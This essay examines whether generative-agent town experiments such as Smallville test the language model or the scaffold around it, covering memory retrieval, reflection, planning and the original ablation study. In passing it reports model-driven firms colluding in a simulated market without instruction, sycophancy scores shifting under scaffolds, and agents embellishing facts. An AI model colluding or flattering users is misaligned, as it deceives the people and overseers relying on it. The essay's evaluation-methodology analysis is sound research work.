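# Do generative-agent town experiments test the language model or the scaffold around it?

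## What is a generative-agent town, and what is in doubt about it?

A generative-agent town is a computer simulation of a small settlement in which a language model, a neural network trained to continue text, supplies every inhabitant's words and choices. Custom software around the model keeps a memory for each of the characters, plans their days and turns the model's text into movement on a map. Researchers let the characters run for a few days of game time and record what the group does. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) began this line of work with Smallville, a village of twenty-five characters.

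The best-known episode from Smallville is a party. Isabella Rodriguez, who works at Hobbs Cafe, started the simulation with an intention that the researchers had written for her: to hold a Valentine's Day party at the cafe from five to seven on 14 February. She invited friends and customers as she ran into them, and spent the afternoon of the 13th decorating. Her friend Maria helped. The researchers had also given Maria a crush on a student called Klaus, and Maria asked him to come along. Twelve characters received an invitation and five turned up. (Park and colleagues add in a footnote that verbs of this kind are shorthand and imply no human-like agency, a caution that applies to any such town.)

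Nobody scripted the guests, and it is unclear which part of the system produced the party. Park and colleagues credit "the agent architecture", meaning the software around the model, with the invitations, the decorating and the arrivals. Elsewhere in the paper they describe characters who were too polite and too cooperative, and they suspect the model's instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests. Isabella rarely turned down a suggestion for her party, even a Shakespeare reading or a professional networking event that had nothing to do with her character. A party is easier to start among characters who seldom refuse anything, so the model's tuning may have contributed to it, even though seven of the twelve invited stayed away. The run could not separate the two explanations because it used a single model, gpt3.5-turbo, in a single version of the full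 software. Park and colleagues left the comparison of models to future work.

### One character's turn

A smaller event shows how the software and the model interact. At 4:56 pm on 13 February, game time, a pharmacist called John Lin is home early and his son Eddy is out for a short walk. The game server detects that Eddy is within John's visual range and passes this to the software, which assembles a prompt. The prompt contains a one-paragraph summary of John's character, the date and time, what John is doing, what he has just seen, and a digest of his memories of Eddy, who is composing music for a class and likes to walk in the garden while he thinks about it. It ends with the question of whether John should react and, if so, how. The model responds that John could ask about the composition. The software revises John's plan from that minute onwards and sends another prompt with the question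 of what John would say. The model returns "Hey Eddy, how's the music composition project for your class coming along?"

The *model* in this exchange is the trained network that produced the two continuations, and the same network could be used to draft e-mails. The *scaffold* is the software that controls when the model runs, what input it receives, what is kept in memory and what the model's output can do. In John's case, the scaffold selected the memories, supplied the question and turned the answer into a conversation. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, describe the scaffold as sitting between the model and the outside world, converting incoming information into text and outgoing text into actions.

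John Lin is an *agent*, a model together with a scaffold that lets it act over many steps. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) note in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* that people use "scaffold", "harness" and even "agent" interchangeably. The *environment* is the simulated world outside the agent, which here includes the garden, Eddy, the clock and the rule about how far John can see.

John also has a *persona*, a description of the character the agent is supposed to play. The researchers wrote his in one paragraph, which begins by describing a shopkeeper who loves to help people. A persona is a set of particulars, and Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) complain in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* that the AI literature often confuses it with personality, the more general pattern that shapes how somebody with those particulars behaves. John's persona reaches the model only through the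 scaffold, as text in a prompt.

The last term, *propensity*, means something a system tends to do, as distinct from a capability, which is something it can do. In Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's example, a model may know how to instruct somebody in making a bioweapon and still refrain. John's greeting shows that gpt3.5-turbo can produce a line of fatherly interest. Showing that it tends to would take many such moments, each with saying nothing as a real option. Even then, the tendency might belong to the agent John Lin and not to the model, because the persona describes a man who loves his family, the digest of memories is all about Eddy's music, and the prompt invites a reaction. With a different persona and a blander digest, the same model might have sent John indoors without a word.

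### What a town result can be evidence for

Some researchers want to use a town to learn about people. Park told Stanford HAI, in *Computational Agents Exhibit Believable Humanlike Behavior* (2023), that this use interested him more than games. His examples were testing a measure against disinformation on a simulated forum before imposing it on a real one, and rebuilding Thomas Schelling's model of segregation with characters richer than dots on a grid. Mou, Ding and colleagues (2024) survey a large body of such work in *From Individual to Society* and explain that researchers turn to simulation because studies with human participants are expensive, hard to scale and ethically constrained. A claim about people depends on how closely the agents' behaviour resembles real human behaviour. Whether the language model or the scaffold produced the resemblance matters much less, provided the researchers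 did not write the answer into the prompt.

A more modest claim is that this scaffold, with this model, in this village, spreads an invitation and gets some guests to the cafe. Repeated runs can support that directly. A claim about the model goes further, for example that gpt3.5-turbo is itself disposed to cooperate and will show this disposition wherever it is used.

The distance between those last two claims can be measured in other kinds of test. Hardy and colleagues analysed leaderboards for agents that do coding, web navigation and similar tasks, and estimated how dependable the rankings are on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of fixed model-scaffold pairs scored between 0.935 and 0.994, depending on the benchmark, while rankings of the underlying models scored between 0.148 and 0.841. The difference is partly a matter of definition, because a model's fit with a particular scaffold is useful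 information for somebody choosing a pair but a distortion for somebody judging the model. None of these benchmarks is a town, so the numbers do not transfer to town experiments, but the distinction between judging a pair and judging a model still applies.

The claim about the model is the one in doubt, and a developer who uses a town in testing before release needs that claim to hold. The developer will ship the model inside a chat assistant or a coding agent, without Smallville's memory software, cafe and neighbours. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call the assumption involved *scaffold-generalization*. They coined the term for questionnaires, where evaluators describe a situation to a bare model and treat the answer as a forecast of what an agent built on that model would do. They consider the assumption strong and unsubstantiated, but concede that whether it is true is still an open empirical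 question. Part of their criticism does not apply to a town, since its agents act over many steps and live with the results. Testing with a town still requires a similar assumption, that behaviour under one scaffold predicts behaviour under another.

Researchers might test a model in a town, rather than in the product it is meant for, because a town lets them study a population of agents. Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic Microphysics* that agents which would not spread misinformation on their own may still form a cascade that amplifies it. They also cite experiments in which model-driven firms divided up a simulated market without any instruction to collude. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists collusion, cascading failures and information leaks among the hazards that single-agent safety tests cannot predict. In *Emergence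 World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) found that agents built on the same model behaved differently in a mixed population than among copies of themselves.

This is a good reason to run populations, but it makes the claim about the model harder to support. Pierucci and colleagues point out that designers choose who can see whose messages, who moves when and what each agent remembers, and a collective pattern may depend on any of these choices. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore recommends testing agents in the configuration in which they will be deployed. A general-purpose town is almost by definition a different configuration.

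### Two simple answers

One answer to the question about Smallville's party is that the scaffold only lets the model's dispositions show. A bare model keeps nothing between calls, so it cannot act on an invitation from yesterday, however sociable its training has made it. Somebody has to supply the memory and the cafe, and on this view that is all the scaffold does. The model learned what a party is, including that people decorate for one and might bring a crush, from the human writing in its training data. "We didn't design anything at a societal level," Park told Stanford HAI. The model's habits also showed through the personas. Mei Lin often greeted her own husband formally at the start of a conversation, though nothing in their home life called for it. There is also evidence from swapping models. Akkil and colleagues kept roles and starting conditions the same in five simulated worlds,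 changed only the models, and got outcomes ranging from stable self-government to the collapse of the whole population.

The opposite answer is that the scaffold determines the behaviour and the model fills in the words. The researchers put Isabella's intention to hold a party in her memory, along with the place and hours, and they put Maria's crush in hers. When one character saw another, the software prompted the model to decide whether the character should react. Many simulations control behaviour much more tightly. The audit in *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), whose September 2026 version covers 576 simulation studies, classed 50.6 per cent of prompts as imposing constraints that settled the outcome in advance. In one study of how fake news spreads, the researchers had told their agents to "demonstrate confirmation bias", and a run with a prompt like that measures whether the model follows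 instructions.

Small details of a scaffold may matter as well. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) includes an exercise based on the Smallville software, in which students run one scenario under two memory designs. It warns, without reporting a measurement, that changing a single word in a persona, or slightly changing how the software weighs memories, can fundamentally alter what an agent does. *Form Without Function* (2026) describes agents with little scaffolding on Moltbook, a live online platform. They had minimal instructions and no memory between sessions, and their social life fell well short of what the simulated towns had led people to expect.

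It is less clear how much of this applies to Smallville. The audit mostly covers experiments much narrower than a town. It places only ten studies under "open-ended agent societies", the category closest to Smallville, and reports that 37.5 per cent of those with enough information to judge avoided steering their agents, which must be three out of eight. Smallville was partly steered, since the researchers told one character to want a party but told nobody to attend. The Moltbook result suggests that a lively society needs memory and goals, but these could be necessary without determining how the agents behave. Someone who thinks the scaffold only lets the model's dispositions show would have predicted the same disappointing result.

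The two answers make different predictions for experiments that vary both the model and the scaffold. Suppose two models, A and B, each run under two scaffolds, and twelve characters receive an invitation in every run. The attendance figures below are invented.

| Pattern | A, scaffold 1 | A, scaffold 2 | B, scaffold 1 | B, scaffold 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result follows the model | 9 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
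| Result follows the scaffold | 9 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Result depends on the pairing | 9 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

If the party reflects the model's dispositions, a given model should draw the same attendance under any scaffold. If the scaffold produces the behaviour, attendance should stay the same when only the model changes. The bottom row fits neither explanation. Each model averages six guests in that row, and so does each scaffold, so a researcher who looked only at averages would conclude that neither makes any difference.

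Smallville's party fills one cell of such a table. Changing only the model, as Akkil and colleagues did, fills the two cells under one scaffold, where the top and bottom rows are identical, with nine guests for A and three for B. A striking difference between models in one town could therefore equally reflect the models' dispositions or how each model reacts to that particular scaffold. Changing only the scaffold leaves a matching ambiguity between the middle and bottom rows.

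Something like the bottom row does occur in practice, although the clearest case comes from question-and-answer benchmarks rather than towns. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three scaffolds, one of which splits a question among several calls and then merges the answers. Overall, the choice of scaffold explained only 0.5 per cent of the variation in outcomes. But on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the splitting scaffold made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 percentage points worse and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better on the same items, although it contained no instruction to flatter anyone. It had dropped the multiple-choice options from most of the prompts while splitting the questions, so the models were no longer taking the same test as when they were questioned directly.

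## How does the Smallville scaffold turn a language model into a townsperson?

A Smallville character consists of stored text and a long series of short prompts, because a character's full history would not fit in one gpt3.5-turbo prompt. Park and colleagues used this version of ChatGPT because the stronger GPT-4 was available only by invitation at the time. They expected the basic parts of the scaffold (memory, reflection and planning) to stay much the same as models improved.

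### The seed

Each character begins as a paragraph of phrases separated by semicolons, and the scaffold stores each phrase as a separate memory. John Lin's paragraph has ten phrases. One covers his job and his wish to help customers, and the other nine concern people he already knows when the simulation starts. For example, he lives with his wife Mei and his son Eddy, thinks his neighbour Sam Moore is a kind man, and likes to discuss local politics with his colleague Tom Moreno.

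*Large Language Model Assisted Experiment Design with Generative Human-Behavior Agents* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2024), which uses the Smallville design for economics experiments, describes a character profile with three fields. *Innate* holds the personality ("friendly and outgoing"), *learned* holds lasting facts such as Isabella's job at the cafe, and *currently* holds intentions for the near future, such as Isabella's party. Text in the *currently* field enters memory and redirects the character's plans. Liu and colleagues could make Isabella and Klaus talk about dividing 1,000 dollars by adding a sentence about the money to both characters' *currently* fields and waiting for them to meet.

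Each character also starts with a partial map, which lists the rooms and objects at home, at work and in the shops it often visits.

### Perception and the memory stream

At each time step in Smallville, the game server sends every character information about the people and objects within a preset visual range. The scaffold records this information as short sentences, such as "The refrigerator is empty," in a list called the *memory stream*. Each record includes the time it was created and the time the scaffold last looked it up. The list also holds the character's own actions, its plans and the conclusions it draws later. Almost everything that one model call passes on to the next goes through the memory stream.

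At this stage the scaffold records everything, an empty desk as readily as a declaration of love, so the stream soon outgrows the context window, the amount of text the model can read in one call. A summary of the whole stream would fit, but it makes the character dull. Park and colleagues asked Isabella what she was passionate about, using the same model and the same recorded experiences each time. The model mentioned collaborations, events and keeping the cafe clean when it was given a summary of all her experiences, but making people feel welcome and planning the Valentine's Day party when it was given a selection of relevant memories.

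### Retrieval

The scaffold makes that selection by scoring every memory against a *query*, a line of text that describes the matter at hand:

$$\text{score} = \alpha_{\text{recency}} \cdot \text{recency} + \alpha_{\text{importance}} \cdot \text{importance} + \alpha_{\text{relevance}} \cdot \text{relevance}$$

Recency is 0.995 to the power of *h*, where *h* is the number of game hours since the scaffold last retrieved the memory. Retrieving a memory resets *h* to zero, which makes the memory more likely to be retrieved again.

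The language model rates the importance of each new memory as a whole number from 1 to 10. The prompt gives brushing one's teeth as an example of a 1 and a break-up as an example of a 10. The model gave cleaning a room a 2 and asking a crush out an 8. The scaffold requests this rating once, when it creates the memory. The importance function in a programming assignment for *CS 222*, a course on the website of Park's research group, therefore only has to look up the existing number.

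Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the query. The scaffold turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers treated as a vector. Texts with similar content have vectors that point in similar directions, so the scaffold uses the cosine of the angle between the two vectors as the relevance score.

These three quantities have different ranges, so the scaffold rescales each one across the memories under comparison, using *min-max scaling*. The lowest value becomes 0, the highest becomes 1, and any value *x* in between becomes (*x* − lowest) / (highest − lowest). The paper sets all three weights, the alphas, to 1. The scaffold then adds the highest-scoring memories to the prompt until the context window is full.

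Min-max scaling reduces the effect of the decay rate. Over forty-eight hours, recency falls only from 1 to 0.79, but the scaling stretches this drop over the full range from 0 to 1. A memory from halfway through the period gets a scaled recency of 0.47. It would have got 0.44 if Park and colleagues had chosen a decay rate of 0.99.

The weights matter much more. In an invented example, a painter has three memories at 4:30 pm on 14 February, and the prompt has room for only one. The query is what he should do at five o'clock.

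| Memory | Hours since last retrieved | Importance, raw → scaled | Relevance, raw → scaled | Recency, scaled | Score, all weights 1 | Score, importance weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing canvases for his show | 1 | 4 → 0.50 | 0.60 → 0.60 | 1.00 | **2.10** | 2.60 |
| Isabella's invitation to the party at five | 30 | 7 → 1.00 | 0.80 → 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | **3.00** |
| Brushing his teeth | 10 | 1 → 0.00 | 0.30 → 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

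With equal weights, the memory about packing scores slightly higher than the one about the party. The prompt then includes the painter's preparations for a show, and the natural continuation is that he keeps packing. With double weight on importance, the prompt includes the party that starts in half an hour instead, and the same model, given the same description of the painter, will probably generate a trip to the cafe.

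A change of model could have the same effect. If all the weights stay at 1 but another model rates the packing 3 instead of 4, the scaled importance of that memory drops to 0.33 and its total to 1.93, so the invitation scores higher. The formula is part of the scaffold, but the model supplies the importance rating, so an experimenter who swaps the model in Smallville also changes what the characters remember.

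Adding an irrelevant memory can change how the others rank. If the stream also held a record of washing a brush forty-eight hours ago, as unimportant and irrelevant as the toothbrushing, the invitation would no longer be the oldest memory. Its scaled recency would rise from 0 to 0.36, and with equal weights it would beat the packing by 2.36 to 2.10. Such clear reversals are less likely in a real run, where the stream is long and a prompt holds many memories, so only those near the cut-off are affected. But the scaffold did sometimes retrieve only some of the relevant memories in Smallville. When Park and colleagues asked Tom about the party, he was unsure whether there was one, but remembered that he had to discuss the election with Isabella if it took place. The scaffold had retrieved his memory of planning that conversation but not his memory of hearing about the party.

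It is unclear whether the released code uses the weights in the paper. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), which surveys memory systems for agents, reports that it does and that all three weights are 1. *Measure Before You Manage* (2026) adapts the Smallville formula for coding agents with weights of 0.5 for recency, 3 for relevance and 2 for importance, and a decay rate of 0.99. These may be new choices for a new purpose, or they may come from the released code. Both papers would be accurate if the code multiplies one set of weights, all equal to 1, by a second set. The documentation of a simulation library, Mesa-LLM's *Source code for mesa_llm.memory.episodic_memory*, names retrieve.py as the file to check and warns that the library's own version is not a strict copy. The difference could affect behaviour. In the painter's case, weights of 0.5, 3 and 2 give the invitation 5.0 points and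 the packing 3.3, whereas equal weights rank the packing higher. Anyone who repeats the Smallville experiment should therefore report the weights the program ran with.

Researchers can also add a term to the formula. The exercise in *Agentic Large Language Models* adds a score for the emotional tone of each memory and multiplies it by 1.5 if the tone is negative. Other things being equal, the formula then ranks unpleasant memories above pleasant ones, and pleasant ones above neutral ones. The rest of the software stays the same, so any systematic difference in the character's behaviour would come from the added term.

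### Reflection

An agent with only raw observations judges other people poorly. Klaus Mueller, a sociology student, was asked which acquaintance he would like to spend an hour with. With only observations to draw on, he chose Wolfgang. Wolfgang lives in the same dormitory, so the two often pass each other, and the model picked the name that appeared most often in those observations.

The scaffold deals with this through *reflection*, in which it asks the model for general conclusions and stores them as new memories. Reflection starts when the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times per game day. The scaffold shows the model the hundred most recent records and asks for the three most salient high-level questions that those records can answer. For Klaus, the questions included what topic he is passionate about and how he relates to Maria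 Lopez. The scaffold then uses each question to retrieve memories, numbers them, and asks the model for five insights that cite the supporting records by number. It saves the insights with pointers to those records.

Reflections can build on earlier reflections, so the conclusions form a tree. One branch of Klaus's looks roughly like this, with the most general conclusion at the top:

- Klaus is highly dedicated to his research.
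  - Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification.
    - Klaus is writing a research paper. (observation)
    - Klaus enjoys reading a book on gentrification. (earlier reflection)
      - Klaus is reading a book on gentrification. (observation)

The model had also read that Klaus talked to somebody about exercise, but it did not cite this as evidence of his dedication. With such reflections in memory, including one about Maria's own research, Klaus chose to spend his hour with Maria.

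The model also affects when characters reflect. If a model rates events at 2 on average, it takes about seventy-five of them to reach the threshold. If another model rates the same events at 3, fifty are enough, so its characters would reflect 50% more often with the same threshold.

### The summary at the top of the prompt

Many of the prompts open with the same paragraph about the character. At regular intervals, the scaffold assembles this paragraph from the character's name, age and traits, plus three short summaries written by the model. For these, the scaffold retrieves memories about the character's core characteristics, current daily occupation and feelings about recent progress in life, and the model summarises each set. Feng, Feng and Qin (2023) argue in *The Role of Summarization in Generative Agents* that nearly every part of the architecture is a form of summarisation.

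A character can change through the scaffold's description of who she is. After other agents suggested a Shakespeare reading at her party, Isabella later said she was very interested in literature. Park and colleagues suspect that tuning made the model too agreeable here too, but the scaffold probably helped, since it stored those conversations in her memory stream and later drew on that stream to describe who she is. An equally agreeable model with no memory might have accepted the suggestion and shown no interest in literature the next day.

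### Planning

Without a plan, characters repeat themselves. If the scaffold prompted the model with only the time and the question of what Klaus should do now, he would have lunch at 12:00, 12:30 and 1:00, because lunch is a plausible answer each time.

The scaffold has the model write a schedule at the start of each day. Eddy's prompt contains his summary and an account of the day before, from his morning routine at seven to getting ready for bed around ten. It ends with "Here is Eddy's plan today in broad strokes: 1)", and the model continues the list with five to eight items: the morning routine at eight, classes from ten, work on his composition from one to five, and so on until bedtime. The first item repeats a phrase from the account of the previous day, which suggests that some of the regularity of life in Smallville comes from the form of the prompt.

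Further calls to the model divide each item into hour-long pieces and then into pieces of five to fifteen minutes, such as eating a granola bar at 4:00 and taking a short walk at 4:05. The scaffold fills in these details only for the near future, since the plan may change. It stores each entry in the memory stream with a place, a starting time and a duration.

Feng and colleagues point out that Park and colleagues do not explain how the scaffold produces the account of the previous day. Feng and colleagues assume that it queries the character's plan for that day. If they are right, the account might include more of what the character had intended to do than of what happened unexpectedly, such as an invitation from Isabella. A character needed the party in its schedule for the 14th to attend. When interviewed, four of those who stayed away expressed interest in the party but had made no plan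 to go.

### Reacting and talking

At each time step, the scaffold gives the model the character's new observations and prompts it to decide whether the character should continue with the plan or react. When John saw Eddy in the garden, this prompt also included a summary of John's memories. To produce the summary, the scaffold ran two retrieval queries, one about John's relationship with Eddy and one about what Eddy was doing, and the model summarized the results in a separate call.

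The scaffold treats John's remark as an event that Eddy perceives. It retrieves Eddy's memories of his father, adds the dialogue so far and prompts the model for Eddy's reply. The model has him say that it is going well and that he has been walking around the garden for inspiration. The two sets of prompts alternate until one character decides to end the conversation. The same model writes both parts, using the summary and memories of whichever character is speaking.

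This arrangement may favour harmony. If a model's training makes it agreeable, both characters in a conversation are agreeable, whether they are making a suggestion or hearing one. Isabella's difficulty in turning down ideas for her party fits that explanation.

### From text to movement

The model can only write that Eddy is taking a short walk, so other software has to get him into the garden. The scaffold stores the town as a tree, with buildings inside the world, rooms inside buildings and objects inside rooms. It describes the part Eddy knows in sentences, lists the areas and prompts the model to choose one that suits the activity, preferring his current area if the activity is possible there. The model picks the Lin family's house, then picks the garden when the scaffold repeats the question. A standard video-game path-finding algorithm then moves Eddy's figure across the map.

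The scaffold also uses the model to update objects. If Isabella is making espresso, the scaffold prompts the model for the coffee machine's new state, which changes from "off" to "brewing coffee". Another call to the model converts each action into emojis for the people watching.

The model receives information about the town only as text, and this caused some odd behaviour. Some characters walked into shops after closing time. Others entered a one-person dormitory bathroom while it was occupied, because dormitory bathrooms usually have room for several people. Such apparent rudeness may come from an incomplete label, and Park and colleagues suggest describing the room as a "one-person bathroom" instead.

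### What code, prompts and the model each decide

The table sorts these steps by who or what determines them. "Hand-written text" includes the prompt templates and the descriptions the researchers wrote for individual characters.

| Step | Fixed code | Hand-written text | Left to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | Cuts the description into memories | Job, traits, relationships, current aims | Nothing |
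| Perception | Visual range, timing, storage | Names and starting states of objects | Nothing directly, though characters perceive actions that the model chose earlier |
| Importance | One request per memory | A scale from 1 to 10 with examples | The rating |
| Retrieval | Decay, scaling, weights, cut-off | The wording of standard queries | Ratings, embeddings and the queries used in reflection |
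| Reflection | The threshold of 150, the last hundred records | Requests for three questions and five insights | The questions, the insights and the choice of evidence |
| Character summary | When to refresh it | Name, age, traits, three standard queries | The wording and what to leave out |
| Planning | When to plan and how finely to divide the day | An unfinished list for the model to continue | Activities and times |
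| Reaction | When to ask; renewal of the plan afterwards | The question whether to react, and how | Whether to react, and the reaction |
| Dialogue | Alternation of speakers, record of the conversation | The question what the character would say | The words and when to stop |
| Movement | The list of known places, the route | A preference for staying put | The destination |
| Objects | Storage of the new state | The question what happens to the object | The new state |

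The last column covers much of what an observer would call social behaviour, including whom a character talks to, what it says and where it goes. But these choices also affect what the code does next. Where a character goes determines who comes within its visual range, and therefore whom the scaffold prompts the model about next. If a model tends to send characters to the cafe, they will meet more people there, and the town will look more sociable even if the model produces no more dialogue in any single conversation.

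### Where the scaffold asks for social behaviour

Some of the characters' sociability was there from the start. About one in six pairs already knew each other when the simulation began. The traits in Eddy's planning prompt are "friendly, outgoing, hospitable", and Isabella loves to make people feel welcome.

The town's election shows how several seeds can combine. Park and colleagues cite the spread of the news that Sam Moore was running for mayor as an example of emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour that nobody programmed. One illustration is a conversation in which John and Tom discuss Sam's chances. The researchers had specified that Sam was running, that John thought well of him, and that John and Tom liked discussing local politics together. They did not write the conversation or tell either man that Sam was running, so the news still had to reach them. Once it did, a conversation between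 them about the election was close to what their descriptions already specified.

The standard prompts also encourage contact, because they raise the idea of reacting. A more neutral prompt would state what John sees and ask what he does next. The existing prompt does allow a character not to react, and Park and colleagues expected that a painter who notices his own easel would usually keep painting. Every character gets the same questions, and no template mentions decorations or romantic dates. So when Maria agreed to help decorate the cafe and then invited Klaus to the party, the model was combining her crush, her friendship with Isabella and the party in a way that nobody had specified. Users could give a character something closer to an order by speaking as its "inner voice", and John decided to run against Sam after such a message.

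An experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests how far a seed's influence can reach. They had Isabella divide 1,000 dollars between herself and another person who could not refuse, a set-up economists call the dictator game. The prompt contained the digest of her memories about that person and asked for the two amounts and a reason. The other person was either Klaus or "Alice Brown", who did not exist in Smallville. At eight in the morning, before Isabella had met anybody, the amounts she kept were distributed similarly in both cases. By ten at night she was keeping about half with Alice and about 62 per cent with Klaus.

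The model was ChatGPT-3.5 throughout, and the evening prompts differed only in the name and the contents of the digest. The digest for Alice contained no relationship with her, and the model's output described an equal split as fair. The digest for Klaus described a day of joint work on the party and his research, and in one run the output justified a larger share for Isabella because she had led the work. Researchers had written the party plan into her *currently* field from the beginning for a different purpose, and that evening it became a reason for her to keep more money.

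The idea that whoever leads a project deserves a larger share was not in the prompt and presumably came from the model's training. Liu and colleagues likewise attribute the characters' strong concern with fairness to human feedback during training. The evidence is limited to thirty copies of the experiment, and the reason a model gives for a number may not be what produced it. Asking for the reason, which is itself part of the scaffold, also made the amounts more stable.

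## What did Smallville's own ablation show?

Park and colleagues evaluated their scaffold in two ways. First, they ran an *ablation*, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see what gets worse. They interviewed characters with some or all of their memory switched off, and people judged how believable the answers were. Second, they ran the whole town for two game days with every part switched on, and counted how many characters had heard about the party, how many knew each other and how many turned up. Smallville is famous for this two-day run, but they did not repeat it with parts removed.

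### The interviews

The interview had twenty-five questions in five categories. Self-knowledge questions asked for an introduction or a typical weekday. Memory questions asked who someone was or who was running for office, and one asked about a Kane Martinez, who does not live in Smallville. Planning questions asked what the character would be doing at a certain time. Reaction questions described small surprises, such as a burning breakfast or an occupied bathroom. Most reflection questions asked for a judgement about someone else, such as what to give an acquaintance for her birthday.

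For each character, Park and colleagues collected answers from five sources:

- the full scaffold, with observations, plans and reflections;
- a version without reflections;
- a version without reflections or plans, which left only observations;
- a version with no access to the memory stream, which they regard as equivalent to earlier agents built on language models;
- a human crowdworker, who watched a replay of the character's life, read its memory stream and wrote answers in its voice.

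One hundred raters each watched a replay of one randomly chosen character and could read everything in its memory. Each rater saw one question per category with all five answers, and ranked the answers from most to least believable. Park and colleagues converted the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a system for rating video-game players. It treats a higher-ranked source of answers as having beaten a lower-ranked one, and estimates each source's strength and how uncertain that estimate is.

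| Source of the answers | Rating | Uncertainty (σ) | Estimated share of raters who would prefer the full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full scaffold | 29.89 | 0.72 | – |
| No reflections | 26.88 | 0.69 | 69% |
| No reflections or plans | 25.64 | 0.68 | 76% |
| Crowdworker | 22.95 | 0.69 | 88% |
| No memory stream | 21.21 | 0.70 | 93% |

The last column is converted from the published ratings, assuming TrueSkill's default settings. Raters would nearly always prefer the full scaffold's answer to one from a character without memory, but about three in ten would still prefer the answer written without reflections.

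Park and colleagues also tested the raw ranks. A Kruskal-Wallis test, which checks whether several groups could plausibly come from one distribution, gave H(4) = 150.29 with p < 0.001. Dunn's test then found a significant difference (p < 0.001) between every pair of sources except the crowdworkers and the version with no memory stream. The Kruskal-Wallis test is meant for independent groups, but the same people ranked all five sources, so a Friedman test would have been more usual. The choice hardly matters here, because with a hundred complete rankings the published H corresponds to a Friedman statistic of about 120, which is also far larger than chance would plausibly produce.

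The effect size is a bigger problem. Park and colleagues report d = 8.16, "or eight standard deviations", for the full scaffold against the version with no memory stream. In most research, d is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores, and 0.8 counts as large. TrueSkill's σ instead measures how uncertain a rating is and shrinks as more people vote, so four times as many raters would roughly double d even if nobody changed their mind. The usual formula also gives about 12 from the printed ratings, and it is unclear where 8.16 comes from. H gives a more informative result, which is that the source of an answer accounts for about 30 per cent of the variation in the ranks. That is a strong effect, though the raters were far from unanimous.

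The four machine versions all used gpt3.5-turbo, so the differences between them come from the scaffold. For example, Abigail Chen described her acquaintance Rajiv Patel as enthusiastic about poetry and artwork when the scaffold supplied her observations, but denied knowing him when it did not. Maria had talked to Wolfgang many times, but without reflections she said she did not know what he would like for his birthday. With reflections, she suggested books or software for composing mathematical music.

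However, part of the result was close to guaranteed, because several of the questions asked for information that the ablation had removed. A character without memory cannot know who is running for mayor, for example. Reaction questions, such as what to do about a burning breakfast, require no memory. Separate ratings for these would have shown whether the scaffold also helps when the questions don't test recall of what it stores, but the published ratings pool all five categories.

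Park and colleagues also removed the components cumulatively, first reflections, then plans, then observations, so the study covers four of the eight possible combinations. The 1.24-point difference between the second and third rows of the table shows how much plans add for a character without reflections, but the study doesn't show how much they add for a character that still has them.

The ablated characters all answered from the memories that the full scaffold had accumulated over the two days, minus the types of record their version could not read. Park and colleagues chose this design because separate simulations would have diverged, leaving raters to compare answers about different events. They expect it to understate the differences, since a character without reflections or plans would not have followed the same path through those days. That seems right for believability. But the ablated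 characters never acted in the town, so none of them had the chance to invite anyone or to forget an invitation.

### Two days with everything switched on

At the start of the two-day run, only Sam knew about his candidacy for mayor and only Isabella knew about her party. By the end, eight of the twenty-five characters knew about the candidacy and twelve knew about the party. Park and colleagues interviewed every character and checked each claim to know the news against that character's memory stream to find the conversation it came from. They found that no character had made up their knowledge.

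They also asked every character about every other character, and counted a relationship wherever two characters knew of each other. The measure is *network density*, the share of possible pairs that are connected:

$$\eta = \frac{2|E|}{|V|(|V|-1)}$$

Here |V| is the number of characters and |E| the number of connected pairs. Density rose from 0.167 to 0.74. With twenty-five characters there are 300 possible pairs, so about 50 pairs knew each other at the start and about 222 at the end. Two characters who introduced themselves once in the park would count as connected, so a connection does not imply friendship. Of 453 answers about knowing other characters, six (1.3 per cent) were invented.

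Five of the twelve characters invited came to the party. Three of the other seven said when interviewed that they had conflicting commitments. Rajiv, for example, was busy with an upcoming show of his paintings. The remaining four had liked the idea but hadn't planned to go.

Park and colleagues report a low rate of invented acquaintances, but they describe embellishment separately and give no rate for it. Isabella knew about Sam's candidacy but added that he would make an announcement the next day, which the two had never discussed. Yuriko described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations*, a detail the model evidently drew from its training on the eighteenth-century economist of the same name. Agents could also fail to recall what they had heard. Rajiv said he had not been following the election closely, although he had heard that Sam was standing.

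Park and colleagues group the town's odd behaviour into three kinds. First, as characters learned about more places, some chose worse ones. Many initially had lunch at the cafe, but a few switched to the bar after discovering it, which the researchers attribute to the software having more memories to search. Second, characters broke rules that the descriptions of places left out, such as shop closing times and the bathroom's one-person limit. Third, characters were too polite and cooperative. The researchers tentatively attribute this to the model's instruction tuning, but they could not check because they ran only one model.

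### The runs that are missing

To find out what the scaffold contributed to the party, Park and colleagues would have had to rerun the two days several times with each component removed, such as memory, reflections or plans. Without memory, characters would forget the invitation by the next day. The other outcomes are harder to predict. The invitation might spread just as well without reflections, because it is an ordinary observation. Without plans, the party might be empty because nobody would have it in their schedule, or the cafe might fill with people who happened to pass by and had nothing else to do.

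The believability ratings do not help settle this, because more believable characters can be less sociable. Rajiv's excuse about his show was a believable answer from a painter, but it meant one fewer guest. Isabella's willingness to host a professional networking event on Valentine's Day made her less believable and may have made her party easier to organise. A change to the scaffold that made the characters more lifelike could therefore reduce attendance.

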